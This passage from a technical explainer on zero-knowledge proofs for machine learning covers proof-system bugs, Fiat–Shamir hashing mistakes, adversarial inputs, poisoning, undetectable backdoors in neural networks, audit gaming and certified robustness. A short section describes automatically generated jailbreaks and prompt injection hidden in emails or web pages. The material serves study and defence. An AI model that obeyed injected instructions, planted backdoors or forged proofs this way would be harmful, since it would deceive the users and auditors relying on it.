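ezkl also uses Halo2, so its security depends on that software as well. In 2025, zkSecurity (2025) disclosed an error in widely used versions of Halo2. If a circuit requested the value of the same polynomial at the same point twice, the verifier ignored one of the answers, and a dishonest prover could put a false value there. The error affected only unusual circuits, and zkSecurity knew of none in production. The maintainers have since fixed it.

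A single missing comparison in the verifier can break a proof system. In the earlier sum-check example, the prover needed the value 37 at the challenge 5. To support the false result (4, 6), it could send −14 + 78X − 26X², which gives 17 at 5, and claim that the value was 37. A verifier that did not calculate the value itself would accept. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes an error of this kind in the zkVM Jolt, whose developers fixed it soon after the report.

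### Fiat–Shamir mistakes and repairs

Existing tools offer little help with errors in the Fiat–Shamir transform. Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed 48 developers and auditors. Of those who answered, 70% thought tools adequately covered under-constrained circuits, but only 25% thought they adequately covered Fiat–Shamir errors.

A common mistake is to leave part of the statement out of the hash. In the first-layer example, the prover claimed the result (4, 5), and the challenge 10 reduced this to the claim that the result's extension equals 14 at 10. Suppose the hash that produces the challenge does not include the result. After making an honest proof, the prover can replace (4, 5) with (14, 14), whose extension is 14 everywhere. The challenges and the rest of the proof stay the same, so the verifier accepts the false result. If the hash included the result, the change would produce a different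 challenge.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports mistakes like this in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In Expander, which uses GKR, the hash omitted the public inputs. In Nexus, it omitted totals used in the lookup arguments. An attacker could often forge a proof by solving a few linear equations, and could even "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Four of the teams fixed the problem within a week of the report, while Expander took about three months and Ceno about four.

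OtterSec attributes the repeated mistakes partly to research papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave developers to work out what to hash. The developer of one component may also assume that another component has hashed a value, and there is pressure to save time by hashing less. The repairs are usually only a line or two of code, but they have to cover every relevant value:

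1. Hash the whole statement before the first challenge, including the circuit, the commitments, the public inputs and the claimed output.
2. Hash every value that the prover supplies, including intermediate sums, before generating any challenge used to check it.
3. Make the software hash each value automatically when the prover writes it to the proof and when the verifier reads it.
4. Separately hash any public values that the verifier receives outside the proof.

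Binius64 was designed around automatic hashing, but its public inputs reached the verifier separately and were not hashed. Developers can test for such gaps by changing one public value at a time and checking that all later challenges change.

### An attack on the transform itself

Even a correct implementation of Fiat–Shamir depends on the hash function behaving like a random oracle. *How to prove false statements part 2* (Green, 2025) explains that a scheme can be secure in this idealised setting but completely insecure in practice. Researchers already knew of such cases, but only in protocols they had designed to fail.

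*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol based on GKR. For any hash function, an attacker can construct a computation and a proof of a false output that the verifier accepts. The computation evaluates the hash function, which lets it anticipate the challenge. The attacker can also turn an ordinary program into another that always behaves the same way but for which they can prove a false output.

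In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circumstances are still highly contrived. For example, the prover has to choose the program. A verifier can guard against this by building the circuit from the published architecture, since testing the prover's circuit would not reveal that it differs. The proof system can also use a hash function too complex for the proved computation to evaluate. This is difficult with recursion, where each proof has to include the hashing needed to check the previous one.

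### Assumptions behind hash-based proofs

Anyone judging a hash-based proof should find out whether its designers chose the number of random checks using the proven Johnson bound or the conjecture that Crites and Stewart disproved.

In the earlier example, where the prover commits to four times as many values as the degree requires, 50 checks would limit a cheating prover's chance of success to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the conjecture holds, but the Johnson bound guarantees a limit of only about 2⁻⁵⁰. This weaker guarantee does not imply that anyone knows how to cheat with that probability. Adding checks does not make up for a weak hash function.

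Protocols can also contain mistakes unrelated to their assumptions. Wen and colleagues cite a flaw discovered in 2018 in Zcash's original proof system, which could have let an attacker create unlimited amounts of the currency.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a circuit, protocol or program meets its specification. For circuits, one approach uses refinement types, which attach a condition to a data type. A developer could declare the output of ReLU to be a number between 0 and 48 that equals the larger of z and 0. The developer must then prove that the circuit's constraints guarantee this condition. The faulty ReLU has no such proof, because −4 also satisfies its constraints. Once the condition is proved, other parts of the circuit can rely on it. The circuit language Coda uses this approach, but it can check only circuits written in Coda,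 and the developer still has to state the right conditions.

Much of the recent work concerns zkVMs and uses the proof assistant Lean. Most of the results in this table come from the review by Kolozyan and colleagues.

| Target | Progress so far | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| unique outputs (Picus) | verified for RISC Zero's circuit for the Keccak hash function | the solver, and the circuit's match with its specification |
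| zkVM constraints (Lean) | proofs for the instruction constraints of OpenVM and SP1 | the tool that exports the constraints and, for OpenVM, the lookup argument |
| protocols (ArkLib, in Lean) | work under way on sum-check, FRI and Fiat–Shamir | the link to the software people use |
| verifier of ZKsync Era, a blockchain system | proof that the code matches its specification | the soundness of that specification |

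No zkVM has been verified from end to end. A formal proof can also be valid but useless if its author stated the theorem incorrectly. Developers can reduce the number of tools they have to trust by writing the circuit in Lean from the start, using a library called Clean. They can then prove that the constraints are correct and that an honest prover can always satisfy them.

Updates are another problem, because a proof about one version of the code may not apply to the next. RISC Zero runs Picus automatically as its code changes, but several other verification projects covered code that is now out of date.

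The zkVM results apply to machine learning only when a model runs as a program on a zkVM. ezkl has its own constraints for neural-network operations, which would need separate proofs of correctness.

### A formal meaning for neural networks

Proving that a circuit matches a neural network requires an exact definition of the network. A trained model may exist as PyTorch code, an exported file and a GPU program, and these versions can differ in ways that are easy to miss. For example, ezkl starts from an exported ONNX file, so its proofs do not cover mistakes made during export.

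*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for defining neural networks in Lean as graphs of operations, each with a precise mathematical meaning. The same graph can use exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or ranges of values, and the ranges are useful for proving robustness. For the example network at (2.6, 2.2), the graph would give exactly 0.2 in real arithmetic, and a reader could compare this with the integer circuit's score of 0.

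TorchLean also includes each matrix's dimensions in its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions. This check would not catch the error of reading W by columns, because W is 2×2 either way. However, an attempt to prove that the circuit and the graph always give the same result would fail.

For training, George and colleagues proved that backpropagation computes the correct gradient for any supported graph, provided each operation's derivative rule is correct. TorchLean can also check robustness certificates produced by other programs, so users do not have to trust those programs.

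These proofs do not cover the GPU code that runs the network, which TorchLean treats as an external component. A mistake in that code could still make the results differ from the formal definition. Using TorchLean with a cryptographic proof would also require a proof that the circuit's constraints match the graph, including the effects of quantisation.

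## Judging what an accepted proof leaves open

Suppose the proof system has none of the faults described in the previous section, and the lender commits to the example network and proves every decision. The applicant at (3, 2) gets a score of 1 and an approval. For another applicant, at (2.5, 2.5), the network computes

h₁ = 2·2.5 − 2.5 = 2.5

h₂ = 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 2

s = 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5

and refuses. An honest lender can prove both answers, and both proofs are valid.

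Both hidden units are active around these two inputs, so the score simplifies to

s = x₁ − 2·x₂ + 2.

Lowering the income and raising the debts by the same amount c reduces the score by 3c. At (3, 2), the approval turns into a refusal once c reaches 1/3, or about $3,333 in each figure. The applicant at (2.5, 2.5) needs half as large a change in the other direction to be approved. If they overstate their income and understate their debts by $1,700 each, the network receives (2.67, 2.33), computes a score of 0.01 and approves. The lender can prove this answer too, because the statement takes the input as given.

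Any useful network must change its decision somewhere, so this does not by itself make the network a bad one. A lender who can verify both figures to within $1,000 faces little risk from small alterations at (3, 2). But the proof does not show how large a change is needed to reverse the decision. Suppose the lender had committed to a network with ReLU(200·x₁ − 298·x₂) as its first unit and everything else unchanged. This unit also gives 4 at (3, 2), so the score is again 1. Near that point, however, the score is 199·x₁ − 299·x₂ + 2, and a change of $21 in each figure is enough to reverse the decision. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, a verifier who sees only a proof of s = 1 at (3, 2) cannot tell which of the two networks the lender has.

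Robustness gives equally little assurance that a lender ran the network it committed to. A network that rejects every loan application is perfectly robust, since no change to the input affects its decision. A lender committed to this network could still tell a friend that it approved their loan, or use another network for favoured customers. A proof of inference would prevent this, but studying the committed network would not, however thorough the study.

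Correct execution and robustness are independent. A proof system must be sound for any weights the prover commits to, whether or not they are good. Robustness depends only on the function the weights define, which is the same whether or not the lender uses it.

### Why secret weights do not help

A lender might hope that zero knowledge at least makes the network harder to attack. Boneh (2025), in *Security of AI systems*, a lecture at Stanford, describes an attack that works even when the weights are hidden:

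1. Send the hidden model many inputs and record its answers.
2. Train a substitute model on these pairs of inputs and answers.
3. Search for adversarial inputs that fool the substitute, and use them on the hidden model.

The last step often succeeds because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others, as the 2013 experiments found.

With the example network, three queries are enough for an attacker to learn how the score changes near (3, 2) without seeing any weights. The scores at (3, 2), (3.1, 2) and (3, 2.1) are 1, 1.1 and 0.8, so an extra $1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score and an extra $1,000 of debt subtracts 0.2. Proofs of inference help the attacker a little, because they guarantee that all three answers came from the same network.

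Zero knowledge does not hide what the outputs themselves reveal, which can be a lot. Boneh describes an interface to commercial language models that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users adjust them. Researchers used this access to extract weights from the models' top layers. Withholding the scores slows an attack, but the attacker can still find the boundary between approval and refusal by trial and error. The lecture also includes a 2016 experiment on Face++, a commercial face recognition service that showed users only its top three matches and their confidence scores. In several cases, photographs with randomly coloured glasses added to the face evaded recognition at the first attempt.

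### How researchers study robustness

Much of the research consists of searching for failures. In Boneh's formulation, the attacker looks for an input x′ that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, subject to ‖x − x′‖ < B,

where f is the model and B is the largest change allowed. A classic method, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the output responds to each input and then moves every input by the same small amount in the harmful direction. For the example network at (3, 2), the score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the method lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With steps of 0.1, it reaches (2.6, 2.4) after four steps. The score there is −0.2, so the attack has succeeded.

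Adversarial training uses such inputs to improve the model. Suppose the applicant at (3, 2) repaid the loan and the trainer wants the model to be robust to changes of up to 0.3. The trainer finds the worst input in that range, (2.7, 2.3), and trains the network to approve it by a wider margin than the current 0.1. Searching for the worst input at every training step slows training, and the search may miss inputs that a better attack would find. A proof of training could show that the trainer carried out this procedure, but not that the resulting model is robust.

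Some researchers calculate limits on a model's outputs over a whole region of inputs, which can produce a robustness certificate for that region. Outside certified regions, the evidence for robustness is mostly empirical. Even if a thousand known attacks fail, the next one may work, because attackers can adapt their method to the defence. To forge a sound cryptographic proof, by contrast, an attacker has to guess a challenge correctly or solve a specific hard problem, such as finding two inputs with the same hash. The problem is usually only assumed to be hard, but many people have tried and failed to solve it, which supports every system that relies on its hardness. A failed attack on one neural network is much weaker evidence that another network is robust. In spring 2025, Boneh summarised defences against adversarial inputs as "No strong defense so far".

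Language models have the same weakness in a different form. Boneh cites a 2023 method that automatically generates jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. These prompts also worked on models other than the one used to create them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or an image. One promising defence limits what a deceived model can do. A first model turns the user's request into a short program, and a separate interpreter then enforces rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. A proof that a web page is authentic and that the model ran correctly remains valid even if an agent without this defence obeys an instruction hidden on the page.

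### Poisoned training data

If some of the committed data are false, even a training run that follows the stated procedure exactly can produce a worse model.

Suppose the lender trains the example network for one step on a record that wrongly lists the applicant at (3, 2) as having defaulted. The learning rate is 0.01, as in the earlier examples, and the target score for a default is −1. This step lowers the score at (3, 2) from 1 to 0.03. It also lowers the score at (2.9, 2.1) from 0.7 to −0.24, so the network now refuses an applicant unconnected with the false record. The record was in the committed dataset and the lender calculated every gradient correctly, so the proof is valid. Boneh mentions a similar result for images, in which slightly changing one training example caused errors on many test examples.

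In most research on poisoning, an outsider inserts false records into an honest trainer's data. Luck and colleagues point out that an auditor faces a harder problem, because the trainer may be the attacker. A dishonest trainer can alter all the data, while the auditor sees neither the data nor the model. Defences that honest trainers apply to their own data therefore give the auditor no assurance.

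Limiting the length of each example's gradient, as DP-SGD does, reduces the effect of a single false record. The false record's gradient here has a length of 14, so with a limit of 1 the score at (2.9, 2.1) would fall only to about 0.63. But a trainer could roughly restore the original effect by including the record fourteen times.

If people signed their own records (see the section on training), the trainer could rule out such copies by proving that each signature came from a different person. Luck and colleagues have not built such a system, and they leave open how to make it efficient and secure against other kinds of forgery. A person's own signature would be poor evidence that they had repaid a loan, so the lender would still need a credit bureau to confirm the outcome.

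### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The classifier works normally on other applications, so the bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor.

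Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The results depend on what the bank can examine:

- If the bank can only send inputs to the classifier and observe the answers, the company can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even if the bank can read the code, it cannot feasibly find an input for which the original and altered classifiers give different answers, although it may notice that the code contains something extra.
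- If the bank has all the weights and training data, the result covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and randomly chosen features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or a statistical problem called sparse PCA are hard. Cryptographers already rely on similar lattice problems for protection against quantum computers.

These results also imply that a network can be robust without anyone being able to show it efficiently. In the backdoored classifier, every input has a nearby adversarial input, so no valid certificate can cover distances as large as the backdoor uses. An efficient method that certified honestly trained networks of the second type at those distances would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

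A proof of training does not necessarily help. In the second result, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish these from truly random numbers, so the proof must also cover where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three possibilities: the bank supplies the random numbers, the company proves that it generated them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The jointly drawn seed described in the section on training serves the same purpose.

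If the architecture, procedure, data and random numbers are all fixed in this way, training can have only one result, so the company cannot add either kind of backdoor. But this works only if the company supplies just the computing power. A bank that also relies on the company's expertise to choose the data and the procedure has to trust those choices.

Training the delivered model a little further does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but further gradient descent does not change it. It is an open question whether backdoors that stay hidden from someone with all the weights can also survive further training.

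Another remedy is smoothing, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Suppose someone has altered the example network so that it approves any applicant whose debts end in 37 cents. If the lender randomly changes the debts by up to $1,000 before each run, they will end in 37 cents in only about one run in a hundred, and the average answer will reflect the ordinary decision. Smoothing works even if the model's maker was malicious, because it guarantees that inputs much closer together than the noise level get similar answers.

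However, the noise has to be larger than the changes the backdoor uses, and more noise makes the model less accurate. A malicious trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. If the lender also wants to prove that its answers were computed correctly, the statement being proved has to specify the noise, and the proof has to cover every run that goes into the average.

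A later result removes the assumption that the tester has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant backdoors in deep networks so that the honest and backdoored versions have nearly the same probability distribution. Even a tester with all the weights and unlimited time gains almost no advantage in telling them apart. If the first layer reduces n inputs to m values, the advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and a thousand values, this bound is about 0.03.

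The theorem requires three things of the network:

- The first layer consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, which training leaves unchanged, and it has far fewer outputs than inputs.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

Only the random numbers in the first layer differ from honest training, so a proof of training has to cover their origin here too. The backdoor works in the opposite way to an ordinary adversarial input, because it lets the trainer find a very different input that produces almost the same output. This could create a false match in a system that compares images. Finding comparable pairs without the key is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard.

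Bogdanov and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. In tests on a single random layer with 100 inputs, the secret key gave them an advantage of roughly a billion over the search algorithms they tried. Their image network reduced 784 inputs to 256 values, which makes √(m/n) 0.57, so the theorem offers little assurance that the backdoor would stay hidden in a network of that size.

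They also report that, in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

### Audits on data the provider has seen

A proof that a model scores well on an audit dataset is often meant as evidence that it will do well on new cases. Luck and colleagues show how a provider who knows the dataset in advance can produce a model that scores well on it but not on new cases, without breaking the cryptography or departing from the stated training procedure.

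Suppose a lender knows that the auditor will use the four past applicants from the earlier example. Those at (3, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4) repaid their loans, and the one at (1, 3) defaulted. The lender puts all four in its training data with the correct outcomes. For each applicant, it invents four neighbours whose income or debts are $100 higher or lower, and records every neighbour as a default. It then trains a decision tree on these 20 records until each branch ends in records with the same outcome.

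The tree classifies all four audit applicants correctly. Luck and colleagues prove that a tree trained in this way approves only people whose two figures are each within $100 of an audit applicant's, so it refuses almost everyone outside the audit dataset. The lender can still give valid proofs that it trained the tree correctly and that the tree has perfect accuracy on the audit dataset.

In experiments with real datasets, usually with 1,000 audit examples, Luck and colleagues produced a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data but under 30% accurate on new data from the same source. A similar attack on fairness audits produced a model that approved both groups at almost the same rate in the audit, but whose decisions in use depended almost entirely on the group. The attacks also worked when the provider knew only part of the audit data. They are easiest with decision trees, which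 can memorise individual examples exactly. A neural network trained on employment data was 89% accurate in the audit and 70% accurate on new data.

An auditor might try to detect forged training data by comparing its averages with those of the audit data. The provider can evade this test by adding more copies of the audit records, which brings the averages closer together. In one comparison of ages, the test statistic for a difference in averages was 0.65 for honest training data and 0.003 for forged data, so the forged data resembled the audit data more closely.

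Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing private models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as designed. The other three did not specify when the provider sees the audit data but suggested using public datasets, which would expose them to the attack. Of the three schemes that resisted it, one makes the provider commit to the model before the client reveals the test set, and the other two check the model's behaviour on real customers' requests.

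### Committing before sampling

The attack succeeds because soundness applies to a fixed statement, and that statement includes the audit dataset. Luck and colleagues therefore define security in terms of the model's true error, which is the probability that it misclassifies a random new case. If t is the highest error the auditor wants to allow and δ is a margin, a secure audit has to meet these conditions:

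- An honest provider whose model has a true error of at most t passes with high probability.
- A provider whose model has a true error above t + 2δ fails with high probability, however it cheats.
- The commitment is binding, and the proof is zero-knowledge.

The repair is to choose the audit data independently of both the model and its training data, which the following order ensures:

1. The provider commits to the model.
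2. The auditor draws n random cases from the population of interest and reveals them.
3. The provider proves that the committed model misclassifies at most a share t + δ of these cases.

Because the model is already fixed, the auditor can use an ordinary statistical bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by δ or more to

2e^(−2nδ²).

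Suppose the auditor allows an error of 10%, with a margin of 2 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, 2nδ² is 8 and the bound is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007, so a model with a true error above 14% has at most a 0.07% chance of passing. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many cases, 40,000, for the same bound. The earlier audit of four applicants is far too small, since even with a margin of 30 points the bound is 0.97.

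To find the necessary number of cases for a chosen probability p, the auditor can rearrange the formula:

n ≥ ln(2/p) / (2δ²).

With a margin of 2 points, this gives about 9,500 cases for p = 0.001 and about 35,500 for p = 2⁻⁴⁰. The auditor has to add the chance of sampling error to the chance of a forged proof. With 10,000 cases, the chance of sampling error is much larger, since a good proof system can reduce the chance of forgery to around 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

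Repeated attempts increase the risk that a bad model passes. If a provider could submit 1,000 bad models, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 49%. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish the failures.

Fairness audits need more data because the bound depends on the size of the smaller group. For the difference between two groups' approval rates, the bound is 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of people from the smaller group. With δ = 0.02 and m = 10,000, it is about 0.0013. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, a simple random sample would need about 200,000 people to include that many. The guarantee is also looser, since a model that passes may have a true difference of up to t + 4δ.

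The auditor cannot safely reuse the data once a provider has seen them. It can collect new cases for every audit, hide the cases with further cryptography, or keep checking the model on customers' requests. The method does not work for properties that involve no audit dataset, such as differentially private training.

Even a perfect audit of this kind measures average behaviour on cases like those in the sample. If the population changes, the guarantee no longer applies. It also does not protect against adversarial inputs, because an attacker can choose an input that would almost never appear in a random sample. The example network could have a very low error rate on honest applications and still approve the applicant at (2.5, 2.5) who alters both figures by $1,700.

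### Directional sharpness

Another way to assess how a model will do on new data is to measure a property of the trained model itself. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, start from the observation that models often do better on new data if small changes to their weights barely increase the training loss. Such a model lies in a "flat" region of the loss, while a "sharp" model is sensitive to small changes. Ordinary sharpness measures test a single change to the weights. Directional sharpness follows the model through a short series of changes:

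1. Use a public random seed to pick a small batch of training examples, and calculate the model's loss Lₜ on the batch.
2. Estimate the sharpness sₜ, which is how much the loss would rise if the weights moved a short distance in the worst direction.
3. Adjust the weights with a training method that seeks flat regions, then repeat with a new batch.

The result is the standard deviation of log(sₜ²/Lₜ) over all steps, with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A low value means the model stays in a similarly flat region, while a high value suggests it was close to a sharp one.

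Across 1,152 image classifiers, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary sharpness measures. Tan and colleagues also compared sound models with faulty ones whose accuracy looked the same to an auditor. The table shows the sound model's sharpness divided by the faulty model's, so a lower number means a clearer difference.

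| Fault | Directional sharpness | Ordinary sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training labels wrong | 0.177 | 0.991 |
| model relies on a coloured square added to training images | 0.084 | 0.963 |
| backdoor from 1% poisoned images | 0.061 | 0.587 |
| large loss of accuracy after 4-bit quantisation | 0.240 | 0.812 |
| faulty model that looks good on a 100-image test set | 0.289 | 0.560 |

The backdoor in this comparison came from a standard poisoning attack. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues implies that someone who has all the weights cannot use any efficient measure, including this one, to detect the backdoors they constructed in their paper.

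A proof of directional sharpness needs only a few training steps on small batches. Tan and colleagues estimate that it would take 89 minutes for VGG-11, while proving the model's full training would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. Both figures are extrapolations from Kaizen's published timings.

A proof of directional sharpness establishes only the value of that measure. The evidence linking that value to performance on new data is experimental, whereas the sampling method gives a bound that holds for any model. An auditor who can obtain enough fresh, labelled cases should therefore prefer sampling. Directional sharpness is more useful when such cases are scarce, but it requires authentic training data, and Tan and colleagues exclude providers who forge their dataset. As in a proof of training, the provider should make its commitments before anyone knows the random seed.

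## Proving robustness without revealing the model

A proof of inference doesn't show how large a change to the input would reverse the decision. A lender can address this without revealing its weights by combining the two guarantees. It first uses the weights to compute a robustness certificate as usual, then proves in zero knowledge that the certificate is valid for the committed network. The input, the distance ε and the architecture are public, and the witness consists of the weights and the intermediate results of the certificate. As with a proved benchmark score, the proof must use the same commitment as the lender's proofs of inference.

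At (3, 2) with ε = 0.25, the claim is that the example network approves every applicant with an income between $27,500 and $32,500 and debts between $17,500 and $22,500.

### Interval and linear bounds

The simplest way to certify such a claim is to follow the range of each value through the network. Here x₁ lies between 2.75 and 3.25, and x₂ between 1.75 and 2.25, which gives

h₁ ≥ 2·2.75 − 2.25 = 3.25

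h₂ ≤ 3.25 + 2.25 − 3 = 2.5

s ≥ 3.25 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.25

A score of −0.25 would be a refusal, so these interval bounds do not prove the claim. But no applicant can get this score. It would require the income x₁ to be both 2.75, where the first unit is lowest, and 3.25, where the second is highest.

Linear bounds avoid this mistake by writing every value as a formula in the inputs. Both units are active throughout the square, since their pre-activations are at least 3.25 and 1.5. The formula from the previous section, s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, therefore holds everywhere in the square. The score is lowest at (2.75, 2.25), where it equals 0.25. This calculation is the certificate that the network approves everyone in the square.

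For other small distances ε around (3, 2), interval bounds give s ≥ 1 − 5ε and linear bounds give s ≥ 1 − 3ε. Interval bounds can therefore certify distances below 0.2, and linear bounds can certify distances below 1/3. No certificate can exist beyond 1/3, because the network refuses some applicants within any such distance. At ε = 0.5, for example, the network refuses the applicant at the square's corner, (2.5, 2.5), and applicants just inside that corner.

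Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, a 2026 paper, describes a zonotope as a list of linear expressions in the same variables. In the example, x₁ = 3 + 0.25e₁ and x₂ = 2 + 0.25e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. The score becomes 1 + 0.25e₁ − 0.5e₂, and its lowest value is again 0.25.

### CROWN's backward pass

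The calculation at (3, 2) was exact because neither ReLU could switch off. The applicant at (2, 1), who has a score of 2, is a harder case. With ε = 0.6, the second pre-activation, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 3, ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, so the ReLU sometimes passes it on and sometimes outputs zero. No single line matches the ReLU over this range, but two lines can enclose it. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.6. Since the score subtracts h₂, a lower bound on the score needs this upper line:

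s ≥ (2x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 3) − 0.6 − 1 = 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.1.

At the worst corner, (1.4, 1.6), the bound is −0.4, so this method cannot prove that the network is robust. The network is in fact robust, because its lowest actual score in the square is 0.2, at that same corner.

Such methods are sound but incomplete. In exact arithmetic, they never certify a network that is not robust, but they may fail to certify one that is. A failure to certify can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the bounds are too loose.

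CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, extends the calculation to networks with many layers. To find a lower bound for a value, it works backwards:

1. Write the value as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each output with a line in its pre-activation. Use the lower line if the output's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
3. Replace each pre-activation with its formula in terms of the layer before.
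4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then insert the worst corner of the region.

CROWN computes upper bounds the same way, with the lines exchanged. Choosing the lines in step 2 requires the range of every pre-activation, so CROWN runs the backward pass for the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the output. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the running time for a network with m layers of n units is proportional to m²n³.

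### Complete verification

A complete method always finds either a certificate or a counterexample, given enough time. One approach is to split the problem wherever a ReLU could be on or off. For the applicant at (2, 1), there are two cases:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.2.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = z₂ and s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, which is also at least 0.2.

Together, the two cases prove that the network is robust at this distance. But every undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units could produce more than a billion. Practical tools therefore try quick bounds first. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a tool that starts with zonotopes. If they leave a problem undecided, the tool turns it into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This makes the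 tool complete, though possibly very slow.

Probably no complete method is fast on every network, because finding a counterexample is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Confirming that no counterexample exists is therefore coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the example network.

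Researchers had also tried to establish how slow a complete method must be. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and follows a single linear formula in each. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n units in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The example network, with ℓ = 2, n = 2 and d = 2, has four regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

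That hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above zero.

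The claim that checking every region is close to optimal is therefore no longer supported. The NP-hardness results still hold because they never relied on the hypothesis. Whether any NP-hard problem can be solved quickly is still unknown.

The refutation does not provide a faster way to verify networks either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

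### PANDA

Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, which proves in zero knowledge that a CROWN certificate is valid. The prover does all the searching outside the proof, which only checks the results.

The public claim has the form C·f(x) ≤ u for every x within ε of the input, where f(x) is the network's output. For a classifier of handwritten digits, each row of the matrix C can compare the chosen digit's score with that of one other digit. The example network has only one output, s, so C = −1 and u = −0.25 express the claim that s is at least 0.25.

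At scale 4, the input (3, 2) becomes (12, 8), ε becomes 1 and the claimed bound on the score becomes 1. After running CROWN, the lender commits to the weights and to every intermediate result, and then proves the following:

1. Multiplying the output weights (1, −1) by the matrix W gives the coefficients (1, −2), and combining the biases gives the constant 8.
2. The positive part of the coefficients is (1, 0) and the negative part is (0, −2).
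3. The score at the worst corner is 1·(12 − 1) − 2·(8 + 1) + 8 = 1.
4. This is at least the claimed bound.
5. The lines that replaced the ReLUs are valid over the ranges of their pre-activations, and those ranges are also correct.

PANDA proves the matrix products with Thaler's sum-check protocol. It uses lookup arguments for range checks, rescaling and splitting the coefficients by sign. Its commitments use elliptic curves but need no secret setup.

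Without step 5, the lender could certify almost anything. For example, at ε = 0.5 an honest calculation gives a bound of −0.5, but the lender could falsely claim that h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂, which would raise the bound to 0.5 and produce a false certificate.

For ReLU, the proof only has to show that the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. Because the ReLU's graph never bends downwards, the line cannot fall below it between them. In the dishonest example, z₂ ranges from 1 to 3, and the false line gives 0.5 and 1.5 at the ends instead of 1 and 3, so the proof fails. The lower line must pass through the origin and have a slope of 0 or 1.

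### The four-point test

Older networks often use S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

or the similar function tanh. A line can lie above such a curve at many test points and still dip below it between them. Suppose a prover claims that 0.1875z + 0.52 is an upper bound for the sigmoid between −2 and 2. The line is above the curve at −2, 0 and 2. At 1.10, however, the line gives 0.726 and the sigmoid 0.75.

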